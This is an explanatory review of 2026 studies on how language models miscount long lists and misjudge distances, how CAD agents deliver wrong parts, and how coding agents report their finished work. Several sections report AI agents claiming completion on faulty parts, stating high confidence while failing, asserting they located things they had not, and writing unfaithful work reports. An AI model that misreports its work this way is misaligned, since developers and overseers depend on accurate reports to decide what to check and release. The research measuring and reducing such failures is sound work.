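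Past the boundary, the wrong answers follow patterns. Some miss by a constant amount, either a few items or a round number near 100 or 50. Others are a round number that the model gives often, whatever the true length. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors past the boundary, answering 312 for 412 items, for example. It made the same error in 31 of 62 cases when it had to answer in words and in 42 of 58 when it had to write the digits separately, so it did not lose the hundred while writing the final number. This model reasons before it answers, however, and could have lost the hundred in its reasoning text. A user sees only an integer, which looks the same on either side of the boundary.

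The capacity also depends on the symbols in the list. One leading model counted to 89 when the items were separated by commas, but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). In a test of 16 models with 11 combinations of symbols, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity (95% interval 50% to 88%), and differences between symbols accounted for 6%. Interactions between the two and noise accounted for the rest. The ranking of models is therefore fairly stable, but a figure such as 317 applies to one kind of list.

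Models count less accurately when a list mixes different items, as real lists do. Dai and Fan scattered the target item among different ones and asked six open-weight models for an immediate answer. The models were right only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts far below their capacity for identical items. A user can't assume that a model with a capacity of 100 will correctly count 40 bolts in a mixed parts list.

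### When reasoning helps a count

Dai and Fan ran 77 models with reasoning on and off and found a median change in capacity of zero items, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens. A shortage of tokens does not explain this result. Sixteen models had used up their token allowance, and quadrupling it for them raised the median change across all 77 models from zero items to one.

Some models changed much more than the median, in both directions. Among the six open-weight models, reasoning raised capacity by 64% in one and 113% in another, but lowered it by 40% in a third. In its chain of thought, the third model recounted the items in groups until it reached the token limit.

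Reasoning did help when the running value had a name. In an object-tracking task, the model reads which objects have swapped places and reports where each one ends up. It can write down the new positions after each swap and find the same swap in the text again. With reasoning on, 12 of 13 models could follow longer series of swaps, and the median improvement across the group was 4.6-fold, compared with 1.07-fold for counting. If this explanation is right, numbering the lines of a parts list should help a reasoning model, because it can use the numbers to find its place again.

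### The count inside the model

Several teams have looked for the missing count in the activations. Dai and Fan found that, in models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, a probe in the early layers recovered the exact count in 69% to 96% of cases within the model's capacity. By the last layer, this share had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points. Beyond that capacity, no probe gave the exact count at any depth. The early layers still held a rough estimate, which rose with the true count but more slowly than before. The later layers didn't turn it into an answer, and the last-layer estimate fell as the true count rose.

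A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations. Changing the count that the probe reads at the last token of the prompt had almost no effect. Shifting that count at every item, from the middle layers onwards, moved the answer in three of the six models by 0.2 to 0.5 items for each item of shift. In another test, they replaced the activations for the last 8 to 12 items with those from a different sequence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b then continued from the other sequence's total in 10 of 13 cases, but the larger gpt-oss-120b did so in only 7 of 18. This suggests that these models carry a running total near the end of the list at least some of the time.

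Much smaller models fail on much shorter lists. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested five models on counting the word "apple" repeated ten times, with spaces between the words. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Probes could still estimate the right count in the layers where the wrong answer emerged. In Llama-3.2-1B, one block of the fourteenth layer changed the leading candidate from 12 to 8, replacing one wrong answer with another. Switching off such a block changed the model's wrong answer, which is evidence that the block causes it.

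Replacing the spaces with commas corrected the counts from Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The two larger models in the study, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, counted ten apples correctly in either format. When Venkatesh replaced the apple in the middle with a banana and asked for the number of apples, they answered 10 and 8, respectively, instead of 9.

Such probes may be reading the length of the text rather than the count, because the two rise together in a list of identical words. Dai and Fan checked for this with mixed lists and could read the two quantities separately. The evidence that models hold some form of count is therefore good, but whether that count is exact depends on the model and the length of the list.

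### Different models miscount differently

Models can miscount the same list for different reasons. Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,300 prompts, with lists of 3 to 15 items. The table shows results for five of the models on lists of common English words.

| Model | Accuracy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | Too high in 89% of errors |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | An even number for an odd length |
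| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | Too low in 99% of errors |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | An even number for an odd length |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | Too low in 95% of errors, most often 11, 8 or 9 |

All seven models counted random strings of letters and digits more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the strings used about four times as many tokens per item. If splitting words into many tokens caused these errors, the strings should have been the hardest to count. The strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have helped. Tokenization hides individual letters from a model, but it doesn't explain why the model miscounts whole words.

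Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B made the same kind of error, so the researchers tested whether one repair would work for both. They reversed the output of a late block and halved its size. This corrected about 20% of the errors on odd lengths in Qwen but only 5.5% in Gemma. In Qwen, it fixed 84 cases but broke 182 others. A developer who finds a repair for one model would have to test it again before using it on another.

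### What counting shows about long tasks

Dai and Fan suspect that counting measures a broader ability to keep a running summary of everything that has happened in a task. Their best evidence comes from time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete. Across 24 models, the correlation between time horizon and counting capacity was 0.74 after controlling for general ability. This was the largest positive correlation among the 66 benchmarks screened, and it remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

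Knowing a model's counting capacity may still not help predict its time horizon. When Dai and Fan added it to a measure of general ability, the estimated gain in explained variance was 0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.30. They also had two models count while doing a second task, to test whether the two tasks drew on the same limited resource. In each model, one type of second task lowered the count, to 67% of its normal level in Claude Sonnet 5 and 81% in Gemini 3.7 Flash. The drop in Gemini was not clearly larger than in a control.

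The researchers say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. Agents also keep written notes, so it isn't obvious why a total held only in the activations should limit them. A coding agent that miscounts its own to-do list may have reached the same limit, but the correlation alone can't establish that.

### Four steps in finding a distance

To find a distance, a model has to read two positions, choose which quantity to measure, fix the scale and do the arithmetic. Suppose a plate has one hole centred at (20, 15) mm and another at (80, 95) mm. The centres are 60 mm apart in one direction and 80 mm in the other, so the distance between them is

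$$\sqrt{60^2+80^2}=100\text{ mm}.$$

If two holes are each 10 mm wide and their centres are 100 mm apart, the gap between their nearest edges is 100 − 5 − 5 = 90 mm. Both distances are correct, but a machinist needs the 100 mm figure to drill the holes, and an engineer needs the 90 mm figure to check how much material remains between them.

| Step | Example of an error | Result for a true spacing of 100 mm |
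|---|---|---|
| Reading positions | Reads 95 as 85 | 92.2 mm |
| Choosing the quantity | Measures from edge to edge | 90 mm |
| Fixing the scale | Takes the drawing to be 5% smaller | 95 mm |
| Arithmetic | Adds 60 and 80 | 140 mm |

All four results could be real hole spacings, so the number alone doesn't reveal an error, let alone the step that caused it.

### Reading positions and doing the arithmetic

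The text-grid experiments in *Stuck in the Matrix* (Bai, Cohen and colleagues, October 2025) show how an earlier generation of models handled the first and last steps. The researchers placed an X and seven letters on a square grid of dots and asked which letter was nearest to the X and which was farthest away. The grids ranged from 10 × 10 to 200 × 200, with ten trials for each setting.

| Model | Five smallest grids | Five largest grids |
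|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 96% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 100% | 16% |

About half of each model's errors were mathematical, and the rest came from misread positions, which became more common as the grids grew. Misreading the position was the main problem in a simpler task, where the model had to name the quarter of the grid that contained the X. The models usually named the quarter that matched the position they had read, but that position was often wrong. Several models did better on this task when Bai and colleagues removed the spaces between the dots, because a long run of dots then fits into a few tokens and leaves less to count. All of these models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

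When a later group of researchers supplied the positions, arithmetic almost ceased to matter. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Indoor to Open World*, asked models for distances between objects in outdoor videos. The two objects may appear in different frames, so the calculation needs the position of each relative to the camera, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the camera's rotation $R$ and movement $T$ between the frames:

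$$d=\lVert (R\,p_2+T)-p_1\rVert.$$

They scored the answers by mean relative accuracy. For a true distance $y$ and an answer $\hat{y}$, this is the share of ten increasingly strict tests that the answer passes:

$$\text{MRA}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{y}<1-\theta\right],\qquad \theta=0.50,\,0.55,\,\dots,\,0.95.$$

The measure is lenient by engineering standards. If two holes are 100 mm apart, an answer of 90 mm scores 0.8, and an answer of 95.1 mm gets full marks even though holes at that spacing would not line up with the next part.

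| Information given | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.175 | 0.192 |
| Both object positions | 0.338 | 0.400 |
| Camera movement | 0.325 | 0.229 |
| Positions, camera movement and formula | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| Positions and camera movement, no formula | 0.592 | 0.854 |

Given all the geometry and the formula, both models computed almost perfectly. Wu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is extracting measurements from the images. They also argue, from the last row, that the models lack the geometrical knowledge to derive the formula. That goes too far for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.854 without the formula, but the drop shows that choosing the right calculation is a separate source of error from carrying it out. The near-perfect scores with the formula are compatible with the arithmetic errors on the grids, because the models there were older and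 had to compare seven distances instead of computing one from a given formula.

### Estimating the scale

A single picture does not show scale, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one farther away. A model can instead guess from the usual sizes of familiar things. Wu and colleagues tested this by changing the sizes of objects in artificial rooms while keeping the layout the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for object size fell from 0.547 in normal rooms to 0.283 in the altered ones, while people's scores barely changed. In the outdoor videos, seeing the images raised the average score by 2 to 6 points out of 100 for five of six models, by 12 for Gemini, and by 23 for people. Relying on typical sizes would be a particular problem for a new part with unusual proportions.

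Current models are more accurate, but their estimates still tend to be too low. *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 23 models explore photographs of real rooms and answer questions about them. For 20 of the models, the median ratio of estimated to true distance was below one. The study then gave the models the views they needed, so they didn't have to search. The share of answers within 25% of the truth rose from about 70% to 84% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and to 89% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, but their median ratios stayed near 0.95.

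Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to errors of scale, because the models had all the views they needed. The way distance was defined could also contribute. The researchers calculated true distances between the centres of objects, so a model that estimated the gap between their surfaces would give too low a figure even if it judged scale perfectly. Unlike the rooms, engineering drawings normally have their dimensions written on them, so a model can avoid the problem of scale if it reads the right dimension.

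People also estimate distances inaccurately by eye. On a subset of the outdoor questions, they scored 0.392 for distance, compared with 0.338 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a person who needs an exact distance normally measures it.

### Wrong distances that look reliable

A user might ask for the same distance again from another photograph and trust the answer if it doesn't change. Bhat and Yamasaki (2026), in *Consistent Yet Wrong*, tested this with 176 pairs of objects, each shown in 2 to 10 views. Several models gave much the same wrong distance across views. Correct answers should also be stable, because the true distance doesn't change with the camera, so a stable answer isn't necessarily correct. Most of the models tested were small and from earlier generations. A program designed only to estimate depth had an average error of 4.6 metres, compared with 5.8 for the best language model, on a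 test set that included long outdoor distances.

Models may also claim to have found something they haven't located. In another grid task, Bai and colleagues hid a word among random letters and asked for its coordinates. The two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always claimed to have found it, but got at most 2% of the coordinates right on the largest grids.

Some current models recognise a gap in their evidence and answer anyway. Liu and colleagues let the models reply that they could not determine an answer. In 37.4% of its explorations, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that it had never seen one of the objects and then answered, in one case after calling its replies guesses. A program that reads only the answers would not receive that warning. Opus declined none of the questions that had no answer in the scene, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra declined 84%. The test rewards guessing in the way that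 Kalai and colleagues describe, because declining an answerable question earns nothing.

### What code and measuring tools fix

Code can calculate counts and distances exactly. One line of Python returns the length of a list, whether it has 11 items or 11,000, and another computes the hole spacing from the coordinates. Dai and Fan switched tools off for their counting tests, so the capacities they measured don't apply to a model that counts with code.

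In *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, Grange and Glantz (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that accepts images, tools for measuring distances between objects in pictures. The model passes the tools only the names of two objects, such as a sofa and a television. A detector draws a three-dimensional box around each object, a second tool places both boxes in a common coordinate system, and a third computes the shortest distance between their surfaces. The coordinates stay in the surrounding program, so the model never has to copy a number or calculate with one.

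| Setting | Distance score | Object size score |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Tools with weaker detectors | 0.26 to 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Tools with the best detector | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Tools with the true boxes | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Script with the true boxes, no language model | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The last two rows differ by only 0.03, so the model was nearly as good as a fixed script at operating the tools. Once Grange and Glantz rewrote the error messages to name the missing step, the model needed no instructions about the order in which to use the tools. In a trial with 80 questions, the new messages reduced tool errors from 138 to 36 and raised the distance score from 0.58 to 0.88.

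The gain from 0.46 to 0.74 may overstate what the tools contribute. The researchers used the true boxes to select the clearest picture of each object for the tool runs, while the model without tools received all 16 pictures. The study also covers only one small model, and a larger one might use the tools differently. Even so, it shows that a model that estimates distances poorly can give good answers if it has tools to measure them.

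### When the model does not call the tool

A model with measuring tools doesn't always use them. For questions about direction (whether an object is to the left or right of someone facing a certain way), a script with the true boxes was right every time. The model with the same tools was right 80% of the time, because it answered 23% of the questions without calling a tool. Without tools, it was right on 25.9% of these questions, slightly worse than the 29.3% expected from guessing.

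Grange and Glantz note that the model tends to skip the tools when a question appears answerable by inspection. Better tools can't correct this, because the model doesn't use them. A model whose confidence is about equally high for right and wrong answers also has no good basis for deciding when to measure. A developer can make the program measure every time, so that the model doesn't have to decide.

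### When the tool gets the wrong input

A tool can also compute a precise answer from bad input. With the weaker detectors, the model's distance score fell below the 0.46 it reached without tools. One of these systems produced depth estimates of up to 10,187 metres inside ordinary rooms. A simple check would reject that figure, but smaller errors are harder to notice. The best detector misjudged the longest side of an object by a median of 14.3%, which is why tools hardly improved the size estimates.

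Measuring the wrong quantity has a similar effect. When Grange and Glantz measured between the centres of the true boxes, the average error was 0.644 metres, because the questions were about the gap between surfaces. Measuring between surfaces reduced the error to 0.077 metres. The centre-to-centre tool did its calculation correctly. Similarly, a program that returns 100 mm for the two holes is correct unless the engineer wanted the 90 mm between their edges. CAD software stores its geometry as numbers and needs no detector, but an agent can still select the wrong faces or the wrong kind of distance, and finished CAD parts do come out with wrong dimensions.

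Code can return a wrong count if the model gives it the wrong input. The model may count the items itself and pass on a wrong number, as Qwen 2.5 32B did when Ait Hou and colleagues asked how many arguments it would send to a tool. It may also copy the list incorrectly. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of identical items into a tool call without counting them. Both copied it exactly up to a few hundred items, then began to make the same kinds of errors as in counting. Code that counts a faulty copy returns the length of that copy rather than of the original list. A program that reads the original file avoids this problem because the model supplies only the file's name.

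## Mechanical parts that build but do not meet the specification

Computer-aided design (CAD) software stores a part as exact geometry. Engineers usually draw the part on a screen, but a language model can instead write a program that, for example, makes a disc 120 mm wide and cuts six holes in it. The software's geometry kernel, which calculates shapes, turns the program into a solid. The model writes each dimension as a number, so it doesn't have to judge distances by eye, which models do badly, but it can still write the wrong number.

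Suppose the six holes belong on a circle 80 mm in diameter, called the bolt circle. With $n$ holes on a bolt circle of diameter $D$, the centre of hole $k$ is at

$$x_k=\frac{D}{2}\cos\frac{2\pi k}{n},\qquad y_k=\frac{D}{2}\sin\frac{2\pi k}{n}.$$

If the program sets $D$ to 76, every hole sits 2 mm too close to the centre and the disc won't bolt to its counterpart. The kernel still cuts the holes without an error, because a disc with a 76 mm bolt circle is a valid solid. The kernel can test whether the faces of a part enclose a volume without gaps, but it has no access to the specification. The disc also looks normal in a picture, since few people would notice a 2 mm difference.

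### Thirteen parts and 122 measurements

To find out how often agents deliver such parts and call them finished, Rodrigues and colleagues wrote 13 specifications in plain English. Five describe simple parts, such as a washer, a four-hole plate and a flange with a bolt circle. Six describe parts with several features, such as a stepped shaft, a pulley blank and an L-shaped bracket. The last two require changing an existing program, for example to enlarge a bore while keeping the volume of material under a limit.

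The agents wrote Python code for build123d, a library that runs on the open-source OpenCascade kernel. The researchers turned the specifications into 122 checks, most of them with a tolerance, and used the kernel to measure every finished solid. They recorded each hole's radius, axis and length along that axis, using the length to distinguish a hole that goes all the way through from one that stops partway. For a bolt circle, they compared the position of each hole with the required pattern.

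Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and qwen3.7-max attempted every task three times under each of three conditions, for 156 attempts per condition. In the single-shot condition, the model wrote the program in one reply and was not shown the result.

In the second condition, the agent received measurements of its part after each version of the code, including the overall size, the volume, the centre of mass and the position of every hole. The measurements came without the required values or a verdict, so the agent had to compare them with the specification itself. Under a rule called measure-then-claim, if the agent wrote DONE in the same message as new code, the surrounding program rejected the claim and sent back the measurements. The agent had four turns, plus one more to confirm its final version.

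The third condition split the work among a planner, a coder and a checker, all using the same model. The checker received essentially the same measurements and decided whether to accept the part. The coder had up to three rounds to produce a part that the checker accepted.

| Result, out of 156 attempts | Single-shot | Measure-then-claim | Planner, coder, checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met every requirement | 100 (64.1%) | 121 (77.6%) | 96 (61.5%) |
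| Claimed completion | 153 (98.1%) | 126 (80.8%) | 89 (57.1%) |
| Claim precision | 64.1% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Silent failures | 22 (14.1%) | 5 (3.2%) | 4 (2.6%) |
| Silent failures among claimed parts that built | 18.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

In the single-shot condition, 36% of the claims were false but only 14% of the attempts were silent failures, because 33 of the 55 false claims were about code that never built. Of the 120 claimed parts that did build, 22 (18.3%) were wrong. This 18.3% is the relevant risk for a user who opens the file and sees a normal part.

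Under measure-then-claim, the agents claimed success on all 121 attempts that succeeded and on only 5 of the 35 that failed. The AUROC of the claim itself was about 0.93, up from 0.50 in the single-shot condition. Rodrigues and colleagues matched the attempts by task, model and repetition, and found that measure-then-claim removed 18 silent failures and added one. The estimated reduction in the rate of silent failures is 10.9 percentage points, with an interval from 3.8 to 19.2. The interval is this wide mainly because there were only 13 tasks.

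### Feedback that an agent can skip

Measure-then-claim gives the agent feedback and also restricts when it may claim to be done. Another 156 attempts were run to separate these two effects, with identical feedback but an older rule that let an agent write DONE alongside unmeasured code.

| Result | Older rule | Measure-then-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| Claim precision | 67.6% | 96.0% |
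| Silent failures | 14 | 5 |

Under the older rule, the agents did about as well as they had with no feedback, so Rodrigues and colleagues credit the new rule for the improvement. That rule only makes the agent read the measurements before it finishes, so the result doesn't show that it would work without them. A more cautious reading is that feedback adds little if an agent can finish the job without looking at it.

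The difference in claim precision is far too large to be chance, but the difference in silent failures is less certain ($p=0.056$). One model, qwen3.7-max, had no silent failures under the older rule and two under the new one. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because the older rule was run three months later for two of the four models, one of them through a different provider.

The rule is easy to adopt because it needs only a program that rejects a premature DONE. But compared with the single-shot condition, an average attempt used 2,821 input tokens instead of 211, and about twice as many output tokens.

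### What the separate checker added

The planner, coder and checker reached almost the same claim precision as measure-then-claim, but they claimed completion on 57% of attempts, compared with 81% for measure-then-claim. They produced slightly fewer correct parts than a single reply. In 53 of their 60 failures, the coder never produced a valid solid. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest this happened because the coder received the checker's remarks instead of the kernel's output.

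The checker rejected three parts that built but were wrong, let four other wrong parts through, and rejected 11 correct ones. On these tasks, an agent that read its own measurements did better than one that received them from another agent. The result might differ with a checker built on another model, because this one shared the coder's weaknesses.

The researchers also asked each of the three roles to list the part's dimensions, and scored how much the lists disagreed on a scale from 0 to 1. Disagreement was 0.518 when the coder never built a solid. It averaged 0.107 for the seven parts that built but were wrong, almost the same as the 0.105 for correct parts, so agreement among the roles was no evidence that a part was right.

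### Accurate models and confident models

The four models differed much more in accuracy than in stated confidence.

| Model | Success, single-shot | Stated confidence, single-shot | Silent failures, single-shot | Success, measure-then-claim | Silent failures, measure-then-claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| qwen3.7-max | 85% | 1.00 | 8% | 95% | 5% |
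| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 0.93 | 21% | 62% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 0.99 | 18% | 54% | 5% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 failed on almost two thirds of its single-shot attempts, yet its average stated confidence was 99%. Sonnet succeeded on 90%, but its average stated confidence was lower. Someone who chose between the two by stated confidence would therefore pick the model that failed more often.

With measurements, some models' stated confidence better separated successful attempts from failures. The AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98 for Haiku and from 0.65 to 0.83 for DeepSeek, but couldn't be calculated for Sonnet, which had no failures left. For qwen3.7-max, with its constant confidence of 1.0, the AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.50. Overall calibration improved, with the ECE falling from 0.32 to 0.09. The ECE excludes attempts with no stated confidence, so some of that fall may come from unfinished attempts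 dropping out.

More capable models failed silently less often. Among claimed single-shot parts that built, 37% from DeepSeek and 31% from Haiku had an error, compared with 10% from Sonnet and 8% from qwen3.7-max. The data don't support the prediction, made before the experiment, that more capable models would build valid solids more often but fail silently almost as much. Measure-then-claim removed the errors in Sonnet's parts without a change of model.

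### How far these figures can be trusted

Thirteen tasks are enough to compare the three conditions but too few to estimate failure rates for engineering in general. Of the 31 silent failures across the three conditions, 19 came from two parts, the L-shaped bracket and a plate with counterbored holes, which have a wider recess for the bolt head.

The bracket's specification is ambiguous. It describes a 60 × 40 mm base and an 8 mm wall, so the bracket is 40 mm deep if the wall stands within the base and 48 mm deep if it stands outside. The grading program accepted only the 40 mm version, so some of the 13 silent failures on this task may be reasonable interpretations. The ambiguity inflates the silent-failure rates but doesn't explain the gap between conditions. Without the bracket, the rate is 11.1% for single-shot attempts, 1.4% under measure-then-claim, and zero for the team with a checker.

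Rodrigues and colleagues also audited their grading program. After an engineering review, they added stricter checks, including one for hole depth, and regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none changed the other way. Of the 48 silent failures in this set, 17 had passed the original checks, so a lenient grader can miss about a third of these errors.

An engineer on the team judged 81 of the parts without seeing the program's verdicts. The engineer's verdicts matched the program's on 83% of these parts, or 94% excluding the bracket task. Outside that task, the engineer accepted three parts that the program had counted as silent failures, which would lower the single-shot count from 22 to 20. An independent engineer would have made this a stronger test.

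The choice of tolerances has little effect on the results. Halving all of them changed no verdict, and quadrupling them still left 15 of the 22 single-shot silent failures. Most were gross errors, such as a missing counterbore or a bolt circle of the wrong size.

The researchers accept that workshop inspection would often catch a wrong outer dimension, but point out that some factories machine and inspect parts directly from the CAD model. If the design is wrong, inspection then only confirms that the part matches it. Errors inside a part are also harder to see, and finding an error late still wastes material and time.

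The parts are common ones that probably appear often in training data, so unusual parts could be harder. But stronger models could do better, since none of the four tested is among the strongest of late 2026. The study includes no models from OpenAI or Google.

### Larger jobs and newer models

Several other benchmarks from 2026 use larger jobs, newer models or both. They measure how often work that looks finished is wrong, but not how confidently the agent presents it, because they don't report a silent-failure rate.

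Structural engineers describe a building as a set of joints, beams, supports and loads, and software then calculates the forces. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) set agents 150 tasks of this kind, including requests with missing information and structures shown only in an image or drawing file. For an ordinary request, an attempt succeeded only if the structure matched a reference, the calculated forces agreed and every other required check passed.

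*CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used real drawings of bridges and tunnels. Agents rebuilt 232 printed pages as editable CAD files, rebuilt 28 complete sets of drawings, and adapted a page to new dimensions in 19 design tasks. A fixed program compared each result with the designers' file.

*Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 briefs for parts and assemblies that must withstand stated loads. One brief is for an off-road vehicle's tubular frame, which must survive a rollover and have at least 1.5 times the strength needed to resist buckling. The researchers tested each design with finite element analysis, which divides a shape into small pieces and calculates how they deform under load.

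Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, tested 13 combinations of model and agent software on 100 mechanical parts in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program. Each task has a score for shape, $g$, and a score for the specified dimensions, $s$, both between 0 and 1. The final score is their harmonic mean,

$$H=\frac{2gs}{g+s},$$

which is low if either score is low.

| Job | Source | Best result | System |
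|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse a structure described in words | Qin and colleagues | 97.3% fully successful | GLM-5.2 |
| Analyse a structure from an image or drawing file | Qin and colleagues | 76.7% fully successful | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Redraw one page | Zheng and colleagues | 91.2 out of 100 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Adapt a page to new dimensions | Zheng and colleagues | 49.1% of changed values correct | GPT-6.1 Sol |
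| Design for stated loads, first attempt | Son and colleagues | 0 of 50 designs met every requirement | Eight configurations |
| Design for stated loads, up to ten attempts | Son and colleagues | 9 of 50 designs met every requirement | GPT-5.5 |
| Build an editable mechanical part | Chen and colleagues | 61.0 out of 100 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The best scores range from 97% to zero, so the size of a job alone doesn't determine whether an agent can do it. The researchers also graded some jobs more strictly than others.

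### Errors that a finished file does not show

In all four benchmarks, agents produced files more often than they met the specification. When Qin and colleagues gave nine language models only general instructions and analysis tools, the agents produced a structural model in 87.0% of attempts. Only 25.0% of attempts matched the reference structure and 22.0% passed every check, so a user who checked only that a model had been completed would have accepted many wrong ones.

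CAD drawings show a similar problem. Engineers sort the lines of a drawing into named layers, such as reinforcement or dimensions, so that they can select or hide everything of one kind. A print doesn't record the layers, although the weight and style of its lines give some clues. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.5 for redrawing the geometry of single pages, but 59.9 when each line also had to be on the right layer. A drawing with lines on the wrong layers can look right on paper but is awkward to edit, though layers matter less than dimensions for safety.

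Design errors are more serious. In one task from Zheng and colleagues, the agent had to lengthen a reinforcing bar in a bridge support from 3,430 to 5,042 mm and update everything that depended on it. GPT-6 Astra got several of the bars right. For another it calculated 7,902 mm when the correct length was 8,712 mm, and it left a fourth kind of bar unchanged, which made all the totals wrong. Across the design tasks, Astra removed 82% of the outdated values but wrote only 48% of the new ones correctly. Returning the old page unchanged would have earned a higher page score on the benchmark.

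Some of the faults that Son and colleagues found cannot be seen in a picture. One spacecraft panel had ample strength but weighed about 70 kg per square metre, while the corrected version, with the same outline, weighed 4.2 kg per square metre. Their headline result, that none of 400 first attempts passed fully, makes the agents look worse than they were. At least three of the nine designs that eventually passed had mostly sound physics from the start and failed at first because labels or mass data were missing from the files.

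The mechanical parts in the study by Chen and colleagues show why one measure isn't enough. For an asymmetric connector, Claude Fable 5.1 got all 44 listed dimensions right but scored only 0.265 for shape, for an overall score of 0.42. For a plate with 86 listed dimensions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero because 12 were wrong or the grading program couldn't find them. Of all 1,300 attempts, 393 scored zero, and only 34 of those were due to crashes or missing files. Chen and colleagues note that the strict scoring can penalise a correct part built in an unusual way, so a zero doesn't always mean the part is useless.

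Newer models have improved quickly on some of this work. On tasks that start from an engineering drawing, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 84.7, compared with 62.6 for Opus 5 in the same agent software. On tasks that require a part and then a modified version of it, Opus 5.5 scored 39.7 and Opus 5 scored 36.5.

### Whether measurement helps on larger jobs

Checks during the work seem to help on larger jobs too, if they test the right thing. Qin and colleagues raised the average success rate from 22.0% to 82.9% by giving the agents specialised instructions and validation guidance for each type of structure, and all nine models improved. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from validation. Even with the higher average, the agents succeeded on all three attempts in only 67.3% of cases.

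In *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents modelled 20 building frames ten times each. With an earlier system, accuracy fell as low as 60% on some of the wider frames. The new system was right every time on 18 frames and nine times out of ten on the other two. It includes ordinary code that checks for duplicate joints, beams that end in empty space and a wrong number of storeys, and makes the agents redo the step if it finds any. The new system also uses different models and gives them explicit construction rules, which may account for much of the gain. The code checks only whether the frame is consistent with itself, so it can miss an error such as a storey height of 4 m misread as 3 m, because every joint and beam can still fit together.

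Son and colleagues gave their agents the results of the load analysis and asked for a revision. One round of revision raised the average share of requirements met by 13.4 percentage points but produced only one fully correct design in 400. In the longest run, GPT-5.5 met 60.5% of requirements on average after up to ten attempts and about 68 minutes per design. One of the two largest improvements came when the feedback, which had mostly covered whether each requirement was met, began to include how far it was missed and under which load. Unlike the agents of Rodrigues and colleagues, these agents were told whether their designs met the requirements themselves, but they still failed on most designs.

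Zheng and colleagues also tried a script that warned agents about lines on unknown layers or with the wrong line style, but it barely changed the page scores of the two GPT-6 models (−0.1 and +0.6 points). The script couldn't detect a line on the wrong layer if the layer's name was valid.

The same limit applies to measured dimensions. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra by having it design 12 parts and assemblies from text, with the chance to inspect and revise its work. All 12 met every listed requirement, and 11 were valid solids. But some had gaps where pieces should join, or moving parts with nothing to drive them, because nobody had listed those connections as requirements. Of three sets of parts that Astra built from drawings, one fitted together, one overlapped and one couldn't be assembled. Its revisions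 often helped, but some increased the error. An agent that measures its work before making claims about it can catch a bolt circle of the wrong diameter, but only an engineer who knows what the part is for will notice that the specification left out a requirement.

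## What coding agents report about their finished work

A coding agent usually ends with a report that lists the files it changed, the tests it ran and what the software can now do. This is more to check than a CAD agent's DONE, a single claim that a user can test by measuring the part. The developer has often seen little of the coding agent's work. Liu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed 13 million sessions with the coding agent GitHub Copilot from June 2026. Users typed few messages, but each started a long run of model calls, and the average session contained nearly 60 calls.

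A developer who gives a coding agent a task and returns hours later uses the agent's report to decide what to inspect, merge or release. Other agents also depend on these reports, because a long job may take several sessions and an agent starting a new one has mainly the previous agent's notes to go on. If nobody notices an error in a report when it arrives, the next stage of the work may build on that error.

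In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) call a claim unfaithful if it is false or if the agent's own records, such as its commands and their output, don't support it. An unfaithful claim may therefore be true but unsupported.

### Claims that agents withdrew

The sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of about 6,000 coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. To find clear examples, Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 passages that Tang, Chen and colleagues had marked as inaccurate self-reports in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. This left 395 claims, of which they classified 339. For the other 56, the records didn't show what had happened.

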